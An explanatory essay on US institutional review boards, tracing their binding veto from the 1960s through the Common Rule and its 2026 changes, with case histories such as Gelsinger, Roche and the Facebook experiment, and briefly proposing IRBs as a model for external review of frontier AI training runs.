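# Institutional review boards as binding veto bodies and as a model for reviewing AI training runs

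## What an institutional review board is and how it came about

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts, if United States federal rules cover the research. The board can approve a study, ask for changes, refuse it, or stop it after it has begun. Most boards sit inside the university or hospital that wants to do the research; others are outside firms that review studies for a fee. Either kind holds a binding veto over the institution's leaders, even though those leaders appoint it. A university president can cancel a study that the board approved but cannot lawfully go ahead with one it refused, however much grant money depends on it.

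The US has about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs), run by some 1,800 organisations, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Universities have the most boards. Independent IRBs, which are not part of an institution that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021.

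The federal rules cover only research that the health department and several other agencies conduct or pay for, and research on products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. They may not cover a surgeon who tries out a new operation with private money.

### One study, from protocol to decision

Suppose a cardiologist at a university hospital wants to test a new blood-pressure drug on 200 patients, and the manufacturer is paying. She writes a study plan, called a protocol, that sets out who may take part, what dose they get, how often they come in for blood tests, and what would make her stop the study. She sends it to the board with the consent form that patients would sign.

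Someone first decides how much review the study needs. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt. A study with no more than minimal risk (roughly, no greater than the risk of daily life or a routine check-up) may go to one experienced board member for expedited review. A trial of an investigational drug qualifies for neither exemption nor expedited review, so the cardiologist's protocol goes to the full board.

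The board must have at least five members from differing backgrounds, such as two physicians, a pharmacist, a lawyer and a retired schoolteacher from the town. They read the trial documents, then meet to debate whether the researcher could get the same answer with less risk to the patients, whether the patients will understand enough to decide for themselves, and whether the researcher is choosing them fairly or just taking whoever is easiest to recruit. A member who is working on the trial must stay out of the decision.

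A meeting is valid only if more than half of the members attend, including at least one non-scientist, and approval requires a majority of those present. A board of the minimum size can therefore meet with three members, in which case two votes against a trial are enough to block it.

If the members want an extra kidney test and a plainer sentence about side effects, the cardiologist makes the changes, the board approves the study, and she may enrol her first patient. She must still report unexpected problems to the board, which must review the trial at least once a year while it runs. If the board refuses approval, she can redesign the study and try again, but the dean cannot overrule the decision.

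### How the committee got its veto

Government documents show that review boards' power to veto research is older than the scandal most often credited with creating it. There is still a lot of truth in the usual account, in which scandal was followed by law.

Before the 1950s, researchers traditionally decided when a study would begin and whom to recruit, according to *Clinical Bioethics at NIH*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, changed this slightly at the research hospital it opened in 1953. Under the policy in NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953), investigators kept primary responsibility for their research, and most projects needed no central review. But if a procedure was unusually hazardous or departed from accepted practice, a group of colleagues had to consider it first. The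 group could recommend approval, disapproval or referral to the hospital's Medical Board. All of the Board's actions were "advisory" to the NIH director, so neither the group nor the Board could stop a study.

In December 1965 an advisory council to the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, resolved that the Service should support research on human beings only if the investigator's institutional associates had first reviewed his judgment. The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, made this review a condition of research grants in February 1966. That July, Stewart (1966), in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*, extended the condition to every Public Health Service award that involved human subjects. The reviewing committee had to reach its own view of the subjects' rights and welfare, how the investigator would get their consent, and the risks and possible medical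 benefits. Nobody with a vested interest in the project could sit on the committee. Each institution also had to file an assurance, a written commitment to run this kind of review, and from November the Service would not consider applications from institutions without one. In December the Service confirmed that these requirements also applied to the social and behavioural sciences.

The 1966 policy was vague about who had the final say in a disagreement. The model assurance that Stewart attached called the committees "advisory groups", and it was up to each institution to explain how it would make sure people followed their advice.

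Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the same year. He examined 22 studies. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* recounts that he found ethical faults in every one, including missing consent and added risk to the subjects. In one case researchers had deliberately infected children at Willowbrook, a state institution in New York, with hepatitis. The investigators were respected and their work had appeared in prestigious journals, so their colleagues and editors had seen it and let it through. The council passed its resolution before Beecher's article appeared, so he can't be credited with the Public Health Service policy. His article made it much harder to defend leaving these decisions to the investigator's conscience, though it gave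 the boards no new authority.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1971), the forerunner of today's health department, had put the veto in print by December 1971, in a guide for grantees. An institution's officials could reject a project the committee had approved, but they could not overturn the committee's refusals or conditions. Only the committee, or another review group described in the institution's assurance, could lift those. The rule may be older, since the department wrote that the guide drew on several years' experience with the earlier policy.

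The department also explained why it wanted a committee when investigators already had to get the subject's consent. It quoted Beecher, who thought informed consent was something doctors "hardly ever achieve except in the simplest cases", and reasoned that no subject could understand the risks and benefits as fully as the committee would. On this view, consent alone was too weak a protection, so somebody else first had to decide whether it was reasonable to ask for it. The whole system still rests on this paternalistic argument.

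The 1971 version did little to make the committee independent of the institution. An institution could name an existing body as its committee, and the department gave a board of trustees as an example, but a veto held by the trustees does little to check their own decisions. The committee also needed no outside members unless the institution was too small to fill it from its own staff.

### Tuskegee and the laws of 1974

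In July 1972 Jean Heller, a reporter for the Associated Press, exposed the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama. Since 1932 the Service had been following about 400 poor Black men with syphilis to see how the disease progressed untreated. According to *Evolution of informed consent in research*, the men were offered free medical examinations, free meals and burial insurance for taking part. Nobody told them that they had syphilis, and many thought they were being treated for "bad blood". Penicillin became the standard treatment during the 1940s (sources differ on the year), but the researchers withheld it. The study was meant to last six months but ran for forty years.

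The Tuskegee study had no review committee of the kind the 1966 policy required, because that policy bound institutions that received Public Health Service grants, and this was the Service's own study. More embarrassingly, NIH, a branch of the same Service, had in 1953 defined hazard to include withholding or delaying an established treatment, which describes almost exactly what happened to the men at Tuskegee. The government had recognized this kind of harm for nineteen years but had given nobody both the duty to review the study and the power to end it.

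Public anger over Tuskegee, along with Beecher's article and other reports, pushed Congress to act. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued regulations on 30 May 1974, and Congress passed its law in July. The department's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974) moved the one-way veto from a guide for grantees into the Code of Federal Regulations, in nearly the same terms. The Secretary could now suspend or end the grant of an institution that failed to comply, and could hold past failures against it when it next applied.

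The department had received more than 500 criticisms of its draft, and the most important here concerned outsiders. The draft would have barred any committee, or any quorum of a committee, made up entirely of the institution's employees. Institutions objected that qualified outsiders were hard to find and harder to keep, and that requiring one at every meeting would give that person an "absentee veto", the power to block a meeting by not attending. The department compromised by requiring every committee to have at least five members, not all of one profession, and at least one with no other tie to the institution, because a committee of insiders would become parochial, but allowing the committee to meet and vote without its outsider.

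Two other disputes affected how much power the veto had in practice. Some critics wanted the committee to check only that subjects were fully informed, but the department refused and kept the committee responsible for weighing risks against benefits. The other dispute was about timing. Under the older policy, a local committee could end up questioning a project that national reviewers had already approved, which a few public groups called an impossible task. The new rule generally required local review before the application, though the Secretary could grant extra time.

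The National Research Act of July 1974 required any institution that applied to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare for a grant or contract for biomedical or behavioural research on human subjects to set up a review board. Until then, the department's rules had rested on the general power of a department head to make regulations. The department cited the Act as authority in *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975), a set of technical amendments. A later Secretary could still change the details of the rules, but only Congress could remove the requirement to have boards.

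### Principles, then a common rule

The Act also created a national commission to work out the ethics of research on human subjects. The commission reported on the boards in 1978 and concluded its work with the Belmont Report in 1979, which GAO treats as the ethical basis of the present rules. The report sets out three principles. *Respect for persons* means honouring people's own choices and protecting those whose autonomy is limited, such as prisoners. *Beneficence* means protecting people from harm, and maximizing the benefits of the research while minimizing its harms. *Justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not keep choosing the same group because it is easy to recruit.

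Each principle has a counterpart in the board's work: informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the selection of subjects. Boards had been judging the first two since 1966. The third was new, and it brings to mind the sharecroppers at Tuskegee. A board could now object to a study because of who carried the risk, even if the risk was modest.

The 1981 regulations mattered most because FDA's rules tied a board's veto to market access, when the government had until then tied it mostly to grants. The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, reissued its own rules that January, and FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1981) set standards for the boards that review clinical investigations of FDA-regulated products. The FDA had first written rules from the department's guidelines in 1971, but the two sets had diverged after 1974. FDA's rules apply regardless of who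 funds the research, so a drug company that had never taken federal money still needed a board's approval, because it needed FDA's permission to sell the drug.

Other agencies that funded research on people had meanwhile been writing their own rules. After proposals in 1986 and 1988, the government published a shared policy, the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991), which took effect that August and is known as the Common Rule. It was the health department's existing rule with modest changes, and 15 other departments and agencies adopted it. The Common Rule gave boards little new power over any single study, but it meant that different funding agencies dealt with the same board under the same terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the text stayed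 virtually unchanged until a major revision in 2017, which most institutions had to follow from January 2019.

### Why people compare AI development with human research

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence look at this history and want something similar for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A training run is the computation that produces such a model or trains it further, including later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to its score. Deployment means putting the model to use, and internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff. The developer profits from both training and deployment, and at present it also decides whether they are safe enough to go ahead. The advisory council of 1965 faced much the same arrangement in medicine,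 where the person who most wanted to do an experiment also judged its risks. The council's remedy was to have someone else review the experiment first, and within six years the government had made that reviewer's refusal binding.

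## What the federal rule lets a board refuse, and who can override it

An institutional review board's (IRB's) veto now rests on two sentences of the Common Rule, at 45 CFR 46.112 in the Code of Federal Regulations. The first lets an institution's officials review and reject a study that the board has approved. Under the second, officials "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the wording in force. The Food and Drug Administration's counterpart for drug and device studies, 21 CFR 56.112, differs by two words, as shown in *Review by institution* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code.

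Officials may not approve a study unless the board has approved it. A ban only on approving research that the board had disapproved would have let officials go ahead while the board was still deliberating, or if it never met. Under the clause as written, a study remains blocked if the board postpones its vote or fails to raise a quorum. The rule sets no deadline for the board's decision, and no study becomes approved because time has run out.

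For federally funded research, the institution must also certify to the funding agency that a board has reviewed and approved the study. The research may "under no condition" start before the agency receives that certification.

The board and the officials can combine their decisions in four ways:

| The board | The institution's officials | Can the study start? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approve, or do not object | Yes |
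| Approves | Disapprove | No |
| Refuses, or has not decided | Approve | No |
| Refuses, or has not decided | Disapprove | No |

Even the first row depends on other permissions. The agency that pays for a study assesses the risks to subjects itself and can turn the proposal down. Officials can also refuse for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as cost or bad publicity, since 46.112 does not list the grounds they may use. A bad study has to be wrongly approved twice to go ahead, so the arrangement guards well against that error, but it does nothing to stop a single mistaken refusal from blocking a good study.

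### What a board can decide, and on what grounds

A board's request for changes under 46.109 is close to an order, because the researcher must make the changes to get the approval needed to start.

A board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond, in person or in writing. The response goes to the same board, which has no duty to change its decision. The board's minutes must record the votes for and against, the abstentions, the basis for any refusal or required change, and a summary of disputed issues. The institution must keep these records for at least three years, and federal officials may inspect and copy them.

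Under 46.111, a board can approve a study only if it finds that all of these conditions hold:

- The study design minimizes risks to subjects, where possible by using procedures that they are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment.
- The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.
- The selection of subjects is equitable.
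- The researchers will seek informed consent from each subject or a legal representative.
- They will document that consent, unless the board properly waives the paperwork.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe.
- Where appropriate, it protects subjects' privacy and the confidentiality of data.
- If some subjects are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, as children and prisoners are, the study includes extra safeguards for them.

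The rule does not require a board to approve a study that meets every condition. Most of a board's discretion lies in the second condition, because the rule has no scale for weighing a subject's risk against the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Two competent boards can therefore reach opposite decisions on the same protocol and both act lawfully.

A board is supposed to count only the risks that the research adds, not those of treatment the subjects would get anyway. It should also ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Suppose a psychologist wants to test on volunteers which kinds of propaganda work best. The board should consider whether the study might upset the volunteers or leave them believing something false, but it should not refuse the study because a political party might later use the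 findings to mislead millions of voters.

This is lopsided, because the board counts the importance of the knowledge as a benefit but is not allowed to count its misuse as a risk. A decent argument for the restriction is that without it, a board could block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the policies the results might support. The restriction suits research that mainly endangers the people in the study. It suits AI development much less, because the main worry there is harm to everyone else.

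### Who gets a vote

Every board needs at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one member with no personal or immediate-family tie to the institution. Section 46.107 does not prohibit one person from filling two of these roles, so the retired schoolteacher on the cardiologist's board can be both its non-scientist and its outside member.

A valid meeting needs a non-scientist, so if a board has only one, that person can block a meeting by not attending. This is much like the "absentee veto" that institutions complained about in 1974. The board can still meet without its outside member, as long as a non-scientist attends.

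Because approval takes a majority of the members present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If six members of a ten-member board attend, and three vote in favour while three abstain, the study fails even though no one voted against it. The board may invite outside experts to help with a subject it doesn't understand, but they cannot vote.

The Common Rule bars a member with a "conflicting interest" from taking part in a review, except to supply information, but it does not define the term. A salary from the institution clearly does not count, because the board must keep a list showing which members are the institution's employees, stockholders or paid consultants. Section 46.107 also does not cover who appoints members, how long they serve or who can remove them. A university president cannot overturn a refusal, but the rule would not stop her from declining to reappoint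 the members who voted for it.

In expedited review, the chair or a member the chair picks can approve a study or require changes to it on the board's behalf, but only the full board can disapprove it, at a meeting.

The revised Common Rule made expedited review easier to use. HHS publishes a list of the kinds of research that qualify, and a study on the list now gets expedited review unless the reviewer decides that it involves more than minimal risk and records the reasons. FDA still requires the reviewer to find that the risk is minimal, according to the text in force in June 2026 in eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*.

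### Control after approval

Approval covers the study as the board saw it. If the cardiologist wants to double the dose halfway through, she has to go back to the board first. The only exception is a change needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. An expedited reviewer can approve minor changes.

The revised Common Rule no longer requires yearly review for most studies that qualify for expedited review, or for studies that are only analysing data or collecting follow-up results from ordinary care. A board can still require it in these cases. FDA kept yearly review for all the research it regulates. Under both sets of rules, the board can also send someone to watch the research or the consent conversations.

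Under 46.113, a board can suspend or end its approval if the researchers are not following its requirements or if the study has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. It must give reasons and promptly report the decision to the investigator, the institution's officials and the federal agency. The institution's officials cannot restart the study themselves, because they cannot approve research the board has not approved.

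All of this depends heavily on what researchers report. The rule requires institutions to have written procedures for telling the board about unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". The rule therefore covers risks to bystanders once something has gone wrong, although its conditions for approval mention only risks to subjects.

### How the government makes the veto stick

The government mainly uses funding to enforce the Common Rule, which contains no fines. Federal agencies may not support covered research at an institution that has not filed an assurance, its written promise to follow the rule. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule for research HHS funds or conducts, approves the assurances, and other agencies accept its approval. OHRP counted 12,533 active assurances in February 2025, according to its *Federalwide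 Assurance (FWA) Form*, a statement justifying changes to the paperwork. That is several times the number of organisations that run boards in the United States, partly because foreign institutions also file assurances and partly because an institution can rely on another organisation's board.

If an institution materially fails to comply, an agency can suspend or end support for "any project", wording that is not limited to the project that went wrong. The agency can also restrict the institution's assurance, so a dean who ignores one board refusal could put all of the institution's covered federal research at risk. Federal officials have used this power against major research hospitals.

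FDA relies more on its control over products. It can stop a board from using expedited review. Under separate sanctions, it can also block new studies under a board that breaks the rules, or disqualify the board. A drug company that ran a study without a board's approval would risk the data it needs to sell the drug.

None of these sanctions applies to a board that rejects a sound study. OHRP also has fewer staff to impose them. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) describes how the office lost employees, including its director, after the Trump administration imposed layoffs and a hiring freeze in spring 2025. HHS dissolved the office's outside advisory committee at about the same time.

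### Ways round a refusal

The Common Rule creates no federal body to hear appeals. If a board refuses a study, the researcher can argue with the board, change the protocol, or look for another way to do the study.

Unless another law forbids it, the head of a federal department or agency can waive some or all of the Common Rule for a particular study or a whole class of research. The alternative procedures must be consistent with the Belmont Report, and the agency normally has to publish a notice in advance with its justification. Agency heads also have the final say on whether the rule covers an activity. A university's leaders have neither power, so a board's veto binds them. The veto is a weaker constraint when the government does the research itself, as it did in the Tuskegee study, because the official who can waive the rule heads the organisation that wants to run the study. The duty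 to publish a justification would make a secret waiver hard to defend, but it protects subjects less than a board that nobody in the department can overrule.

The other way past a refusal is to ask a different board. Officials may not approve research that "an IRB" has not approved, but no provision makes the first board's refusal binding on other boards. An institution can rely on an outside board if the two document who is responsible for what. The rule does not require a researcher to tell the second board about the first one's decision. Under the 1971 guide, only the original committee, or another group described in the institution's assurance, could lift a refusal. Today's assurance no longer names particular boards, and the institution promises only that the boards it uses will be registered with OHRP.

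The federal rule lets a researcher take a refused study to a second board. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals seem worse. With no appeal, a second board is the only remedy for a researcher whose first board was ignorant or overcautious. But it also lets researchers shop for approval, particularly when independent IRBs compete for fees. An institution can forbid the practice, but then institutional policy, not federal law, makes the refusal final.

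Since January 2020, the revised Common Rule has required US institutions that take part in the same covered study to rely on a single IRB for the American part of the work, unless another law, including tribal law, requires more than one board or the funding agency decides that a single board is unsuitable. The agency picks the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes.

In a federally funded trial at forty hospitals, each hospital could once insist on review by its own board, and a refusal might remove only that hospital from the trial. Now one board reviews the trial for all forty, and it can approve the trial or stop it at every site. Even if the board approves, officials at each hospital can still keep their own hospital out. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed requiring a single board for the studies the agency regulates, but as of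 June 2026 the agency's rules still only permitted institutions to share one.

### Research that never reaches the board

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether an activity qualifies depends on its purpose, regardless of how dangerous it is. A surgeon who tries a drastic procedure purely to save her patient is not doing research in this sense, while a student who asks classmates about their sleep may well be.

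The revised text also lists activities that do not count as research. These include journalism and oral history about particular people, public health surveillance by or for a health authority, information gathering for criminal investigations, and authorized intelligence and defence operations. Some of these can seriously harm people, but the list partly reflects a judgment that review boards are the wrong bodies to supervise reporters or spies.

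Other studies count as research but are exempt. The revised rule has eight exempt categories, which cover, among other things:

- ordinary teaching methods in schools
- surveys and interviews, if the answers are anonymous or would do the subjects no real damage if they got out
- taste tests of wholesome food
- some research on existing records and samples
- studies of federal benefit programmes
- "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to take part, such as having them play an online game or solve puzzles with noise in the background

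A board still does a limited review for some of these categories, mostly to check that researchers will protect people's privacy. The rule does not specify who at the institution decides that a study is exempt, even though that person can keep a study away from the board altogether.

The largest gap is privately funded research, which the Common Rule generally does not cover. Even a federally funded study is covered only if the agency funding it has adopted the rule, and AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, did not finalize its adoption until October 2024. FDA's rules cover some privately funded research. According to Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization*, they apply only to clinical investigations that need FDA's permission to use an investigational product, or whose results will be submitted to FDA in support of a product or held for its inspection. A foundation-funded psychology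 experiment falls under neither set of rules, even if it is risky.

Ghose reported in *An Overhaul for Human Research* that the government considered closing this gap by covering every study at an institution that received government funding, even if a drug company paid for the study. The current rule has no such provision. It still affects private research indirectly, because an agency deciding on a new grant may consider the applicants' past failures to protect subjects, even in research that no federal rule covered.

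### Unchecking the box

Until 2026, a US institution could check a box on OHRP's assurance form to apply the Common Rule to all its nonexempt research on human subjects, whoever paid for it. OHRP could then investigate the institution's privately funded studies as well. An institution that preferred flexibility could leave the box empty or uncheck it, and apply the rule only where funding required it.

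OHRP has removed the box. It announced the timetable in its *February/March Newsletter* (2026), and by late April HHS was telling institutions that the new form was available. The assurance in the *FWA Form to 2029* covers only research that federal agencies conduct or support. OHRP had argued that the Common Rule never required the option, and that a shorter form would reduce the burden on institutions by an estimated ten minutes per application.

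The change matters for the veto because an institution's leaders can now exempt privately funded studies from board review without breaking a promise to the government. The institution can still send every such study to its board, but it does so under its own policy, which its leaders can rewrite. Where neither FDA's rules nor state law applies, the board's refusal binds those leaders only as long as they want it to. A commenter on OHRP's plan warned that removing the box would affect which research some states' protections cover, and gave Virginia as an example. OHRP replied that it had delayed the change to give institutions time to coordinate with their legislatures.

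Many people who run review boards welcome the flexibility. After HHS dissolved its advisory committee, former members made up most of a new private body, the National Committee for Human Research Protections. Its first project is a simpler way to approve minimal-risk studies that no federal rule covers. An administrator in the board's office would review these studies without having to assign each one to a federal category. Ben Mooso, a board administration specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said on the committee's webcast in December 2025 that boards' workloads were growing while their resources stayed flat or fell. Molly Klote, a former director of OHRP, complained to Report on Research Compliance about staff who spend time on formatting errors in consent forms for no-risk studies when they could be monitoring dangerous ones.

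Klote also warned against letting administrative approval become a rubber stamp, and said institutions should write the new policy and train people in it before they drop the old one. Eric Mah, speaking at the same webcast, said committee members still thought that any study with more than minimal risk should go to a full board under the Common Rule's procedures, even if it had no federal funding. The new assurance form gives an institution no way to promise OHRP that it will review unfunded studies this way.

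## Case histories since boards gained the power to refuse

In the best-known cases since 1974, a board either approved a study that killed someone or never reviewed the study. These cases show several ways a legally absolute veto can fail to protect participants, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it works.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died on 17 September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused him with a genetically altered virus. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia properly. Diet and drugs generally controlled it, though he had fallen into a coma the previous December. According to *The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008), his was the first death that doctors directly attributed to gene transfer.

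The trial was meant to find a safe dose, so nobody expected it to benefit its subjects. The researchers gave successive groups larger doses of the virus, which carried a working copy of the faulty gene. Gelsinger was the eighteenth and last subject, and the second to get the highest dose. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and his organs failed.

Review boards at Penn's medical center and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had approved the trial, as had the FDA and NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which at the time also had to approve gene-transfer studies. The RAC voted 12 to 1 in favour in December 1995, with four abstentions, after a long discussion in which some members objected to enrolling people who were only mildly ill. Some also disliked the plan to infuse large amounts of virus directly into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed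 to use the general bloodstream instead.

When the FDA approved the trial in 1997, it had the researchers reverse that change. The virus would travel to the liver anyway, so it seemed safer to send it there directly in the hope that it would stay. Nobody told the RAC. After Gelsinger's death, an NIH report suggested that the dose had overwhelmed his liver and spilled into the rest of his body. The RAC's preferred route might not have saved him, since it would also have put the virus into his blood. But several layers of approval protect subjects less than they seem to if one reviewer can undo another's safety condition without telling the other.

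The researchers had first planned to test the treatment on dying newborns. Arthur Caplan was a bioethicist in the department of James Wilson, who directed Penn's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial. Caplan favoured adults with mild disease because they could consent for themselves and doctors could more easily tell the treatment's side effects from the disease. These are good reasons, but the change meant that the trial exposed people to its risks who had much more to lose.

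Wilson and his immediate family also held 30 percent of Genovo, a company that had rights to market his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. A separate university committee let him keep the stock on condition that it carried no voting rights. The consent form mentioned the financial interests of Wilson, Genovo and the university in one sentence, without amounts.

It is less clear what the review board knew once the trial was running. The FDA accused Wilson of giving it "misleading and inaccurate statements" and said that Gelsinger's test results should have kept him out of the study, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher* (2000). The FDA also found that the researchers had altered the approved consent form and had not reported relevant safety data, though the National Academies note that some facts are contested. The institute's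 reply, published in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac as *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA* (2000), said that no evidence linked Gelsinger's ammonia level before the infusion to his death. Penn paid $517,496 in 2005 to settle the government's claims. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case* reports that the parties admitted nothing and maintained that they had acted lawfully.

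If the FDA was right, the board lacked the facts it needed to stop the trial in time. Even with every missing report, though, the board might have been too busy to notice the one that mattered. An outside panel appointed by Penn's president found that the university's boards handled three to four thousand protocols a year, with about 80 adverse event reports for every hundred protocols, or at least 2,400 reports a year. The panel's recommendations, in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Report of Independent Panel* (2000), included a lighter workload and access to someone who understood gene therapy.

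### Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche was a healthy volunteer in a Johns Hopkins study of how deep breaths relax the airways. In 2001 she inhaled the drug hexamethonium as part of the study and died. She was the third subject to receive it.

The board at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center had approved the study without knowing some basic facts about the drug. The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) told Hopkins that July that published research linked hexamethonium to lung damage, and that a routine database search or a recent pathology textbook would have revealed this. Neither the researchers nor the board had found it. The board had no animal data on inhaling the drug and did not ask for any. It did not know until Roche was in hospital that the researchers had bought the drug from a chemical supplier whose label said it was for laboratory use only. The consent form called hexamethonium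 a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage.

Another warning came after the study began, when the first subject to inhale the drug had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers gave the drug to another subject before those symptoms had cleared and before reporting them to the board. They also changed the drug solution and the delivery equipment without the board's approval.

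OHRP's most damning finding was that the board never discussed the study at a meeting. It was too risky for expedited review, but a small subcommittee handled most such studies at Hopkins, and the full boards neither heard them presented nor discussed them. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP thought the boards' members and staff were sincere and hard-working but probably had far too much to do.

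Hopkins disagreed about the meetings, arguing that the subcommittee's work ensured that someone had identified the important issues before the full board met. OHRP replied that the subcommittee was replacing the board's review when it should have been preparing for it. Hopkins had already conceded in its own investigation that the board lacked enough evidence to be confident that inhaled hexamethonium was safe.

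The Bayview board therefore never met to consider a veto. A proper meeting might also have missed the danger, because the members would have read the same incomplete file, but it would at least have given more people a chance to ask where the drug came from.

On 19 July OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded human research at Hopkins. The order affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Participants already enrolled could continue only if this was in their best interests. Hopkins called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", as quoted in News On 6's *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*.

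OHRP lifted the general suspension three days later, after Hopkins promised to add a fourth board and train its members. Studies that had missed a required full-board review in the past year stayed suspended until they got one. OHRP acknowledged that the paperwork Hopkins had sent it the previous December had not revealed the problem. Its staff discovered how little the boards discussed only during a three-day site visit after Roche's death, when they read files and listened to tapes of meetings.

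### The suspensions of 1998–2001

Hopkins was the most prominent of several institutions that federal officials punished this way. The Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), which became OHRP in 2000, had suspended research at Rush Presbyterian in Chicago in autumn 1998, the West Los Angeles veterans' hospital in March 1999 and Duke that May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Suspends Clinical Research at Duke* (1999). Black's *Research and Human Subjects* adds the University of Illinois at Chicago, Virginia Commonwealth University and the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

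The crackdown began before either of the two deaths that people often use to explain it. *AstralCodexTen IRB history error* traces it to June 1998, when the health department's Inspector General warned that boards had too much work and too many conflicts of interest. The Inspector General did not claim that researchers were widely abusing their subjects.

OPRR had investigated just one institution on site in the 14 months before that warning. In the next 22 months it visited ten, examined documents from more than 140 others, and made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000). The FDA's routine inspections of boards rose from 213 in fiscal year 1997 to 336 in 1999.

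Many of the faults were procedural. The official who explained the West Los Angeles suspension spoke of "process violations" and blamed the hospital's management, not its science, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). But some procedural faults affected subjects. The Inspector General describes a board that failed to review a study's recruitment methods, including a document on how to persuade reluctant people to join. Some people filed a complaint because the researchers kept contacting them after they had refused.

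These suspensions gave boards more reason to fear keeping poor records than delaying or refusing a good study. A delay or refusal still annoyed only one investigator, but poor records could cause the whole university to lose its permission to do federally funded research on people. University leaders who had treated the board as a nuisance now had a reason to fund it, and the board had a reason to document everything and, when in doubt, to ask for more.

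Institutions appear to have responded. Duke added a second board and promised to re-review 274 protocols, and Stanford checked its record-keeping, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Duke research ban echoes around US* (1999). Attendance at the annual meeting of the main professional group for research ethics rose from about 900 to 1,300 in a year. The Inspector General found that boards at a number of institutions had gained more support because of enforcement, and thought other institutions had probably taken note.

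It is much harder to say whether subjects became safer. The Inspector General had wanted inspectors to look at how researchers approached potential subjects and how boards weighed risks against benefits. By 2000 the FDA was doing many more inspections, but they were still narrow compliance checks. The Inspector General also complained that boards spent too much effort on reviews of "questionable protective value". The suspensions led to more money and authority for boards, but they also encouraged the paperwork the Inspector General had hoped to cut.

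### The Facebook experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw in their News Feeds, the lists of posts from their friends. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positively themselves. The effect was tiny, about one fewer positive word per thousand, but many people were angry when they learned of the experiment in 2014. Facebook had treated its general data policy as the users' consent.

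One of the three authors, Jeffrey Hancock, was a Cornell professor, and another had been his graduate student at the time. Cornell's board concluded that the study did not need its review, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results, according to the university's statement in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. Cornell described the researchers' early role as "initial discussions", but the published paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

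Verma, the journal's editor, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The Facebook paper stayed in print.

A board might well have approved the same experiment at a university, because boards can waive consent for some low-risk studies and hiding a few cheerful posts for a week is not very dangerous. The case matters mainly because a company could experiment on hundreds of thousands of people, and the only board involved decided it had nothing to review.

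President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments had earlier supported extending the Common Rule to such research. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) reports that the prevailing view was that the extension would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially as most of the studies would be low-risk. This is a fair objection to reviewing every website test, but a weaker one to reviewing a company's riskier experiments.

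### Injections in hotel rooms

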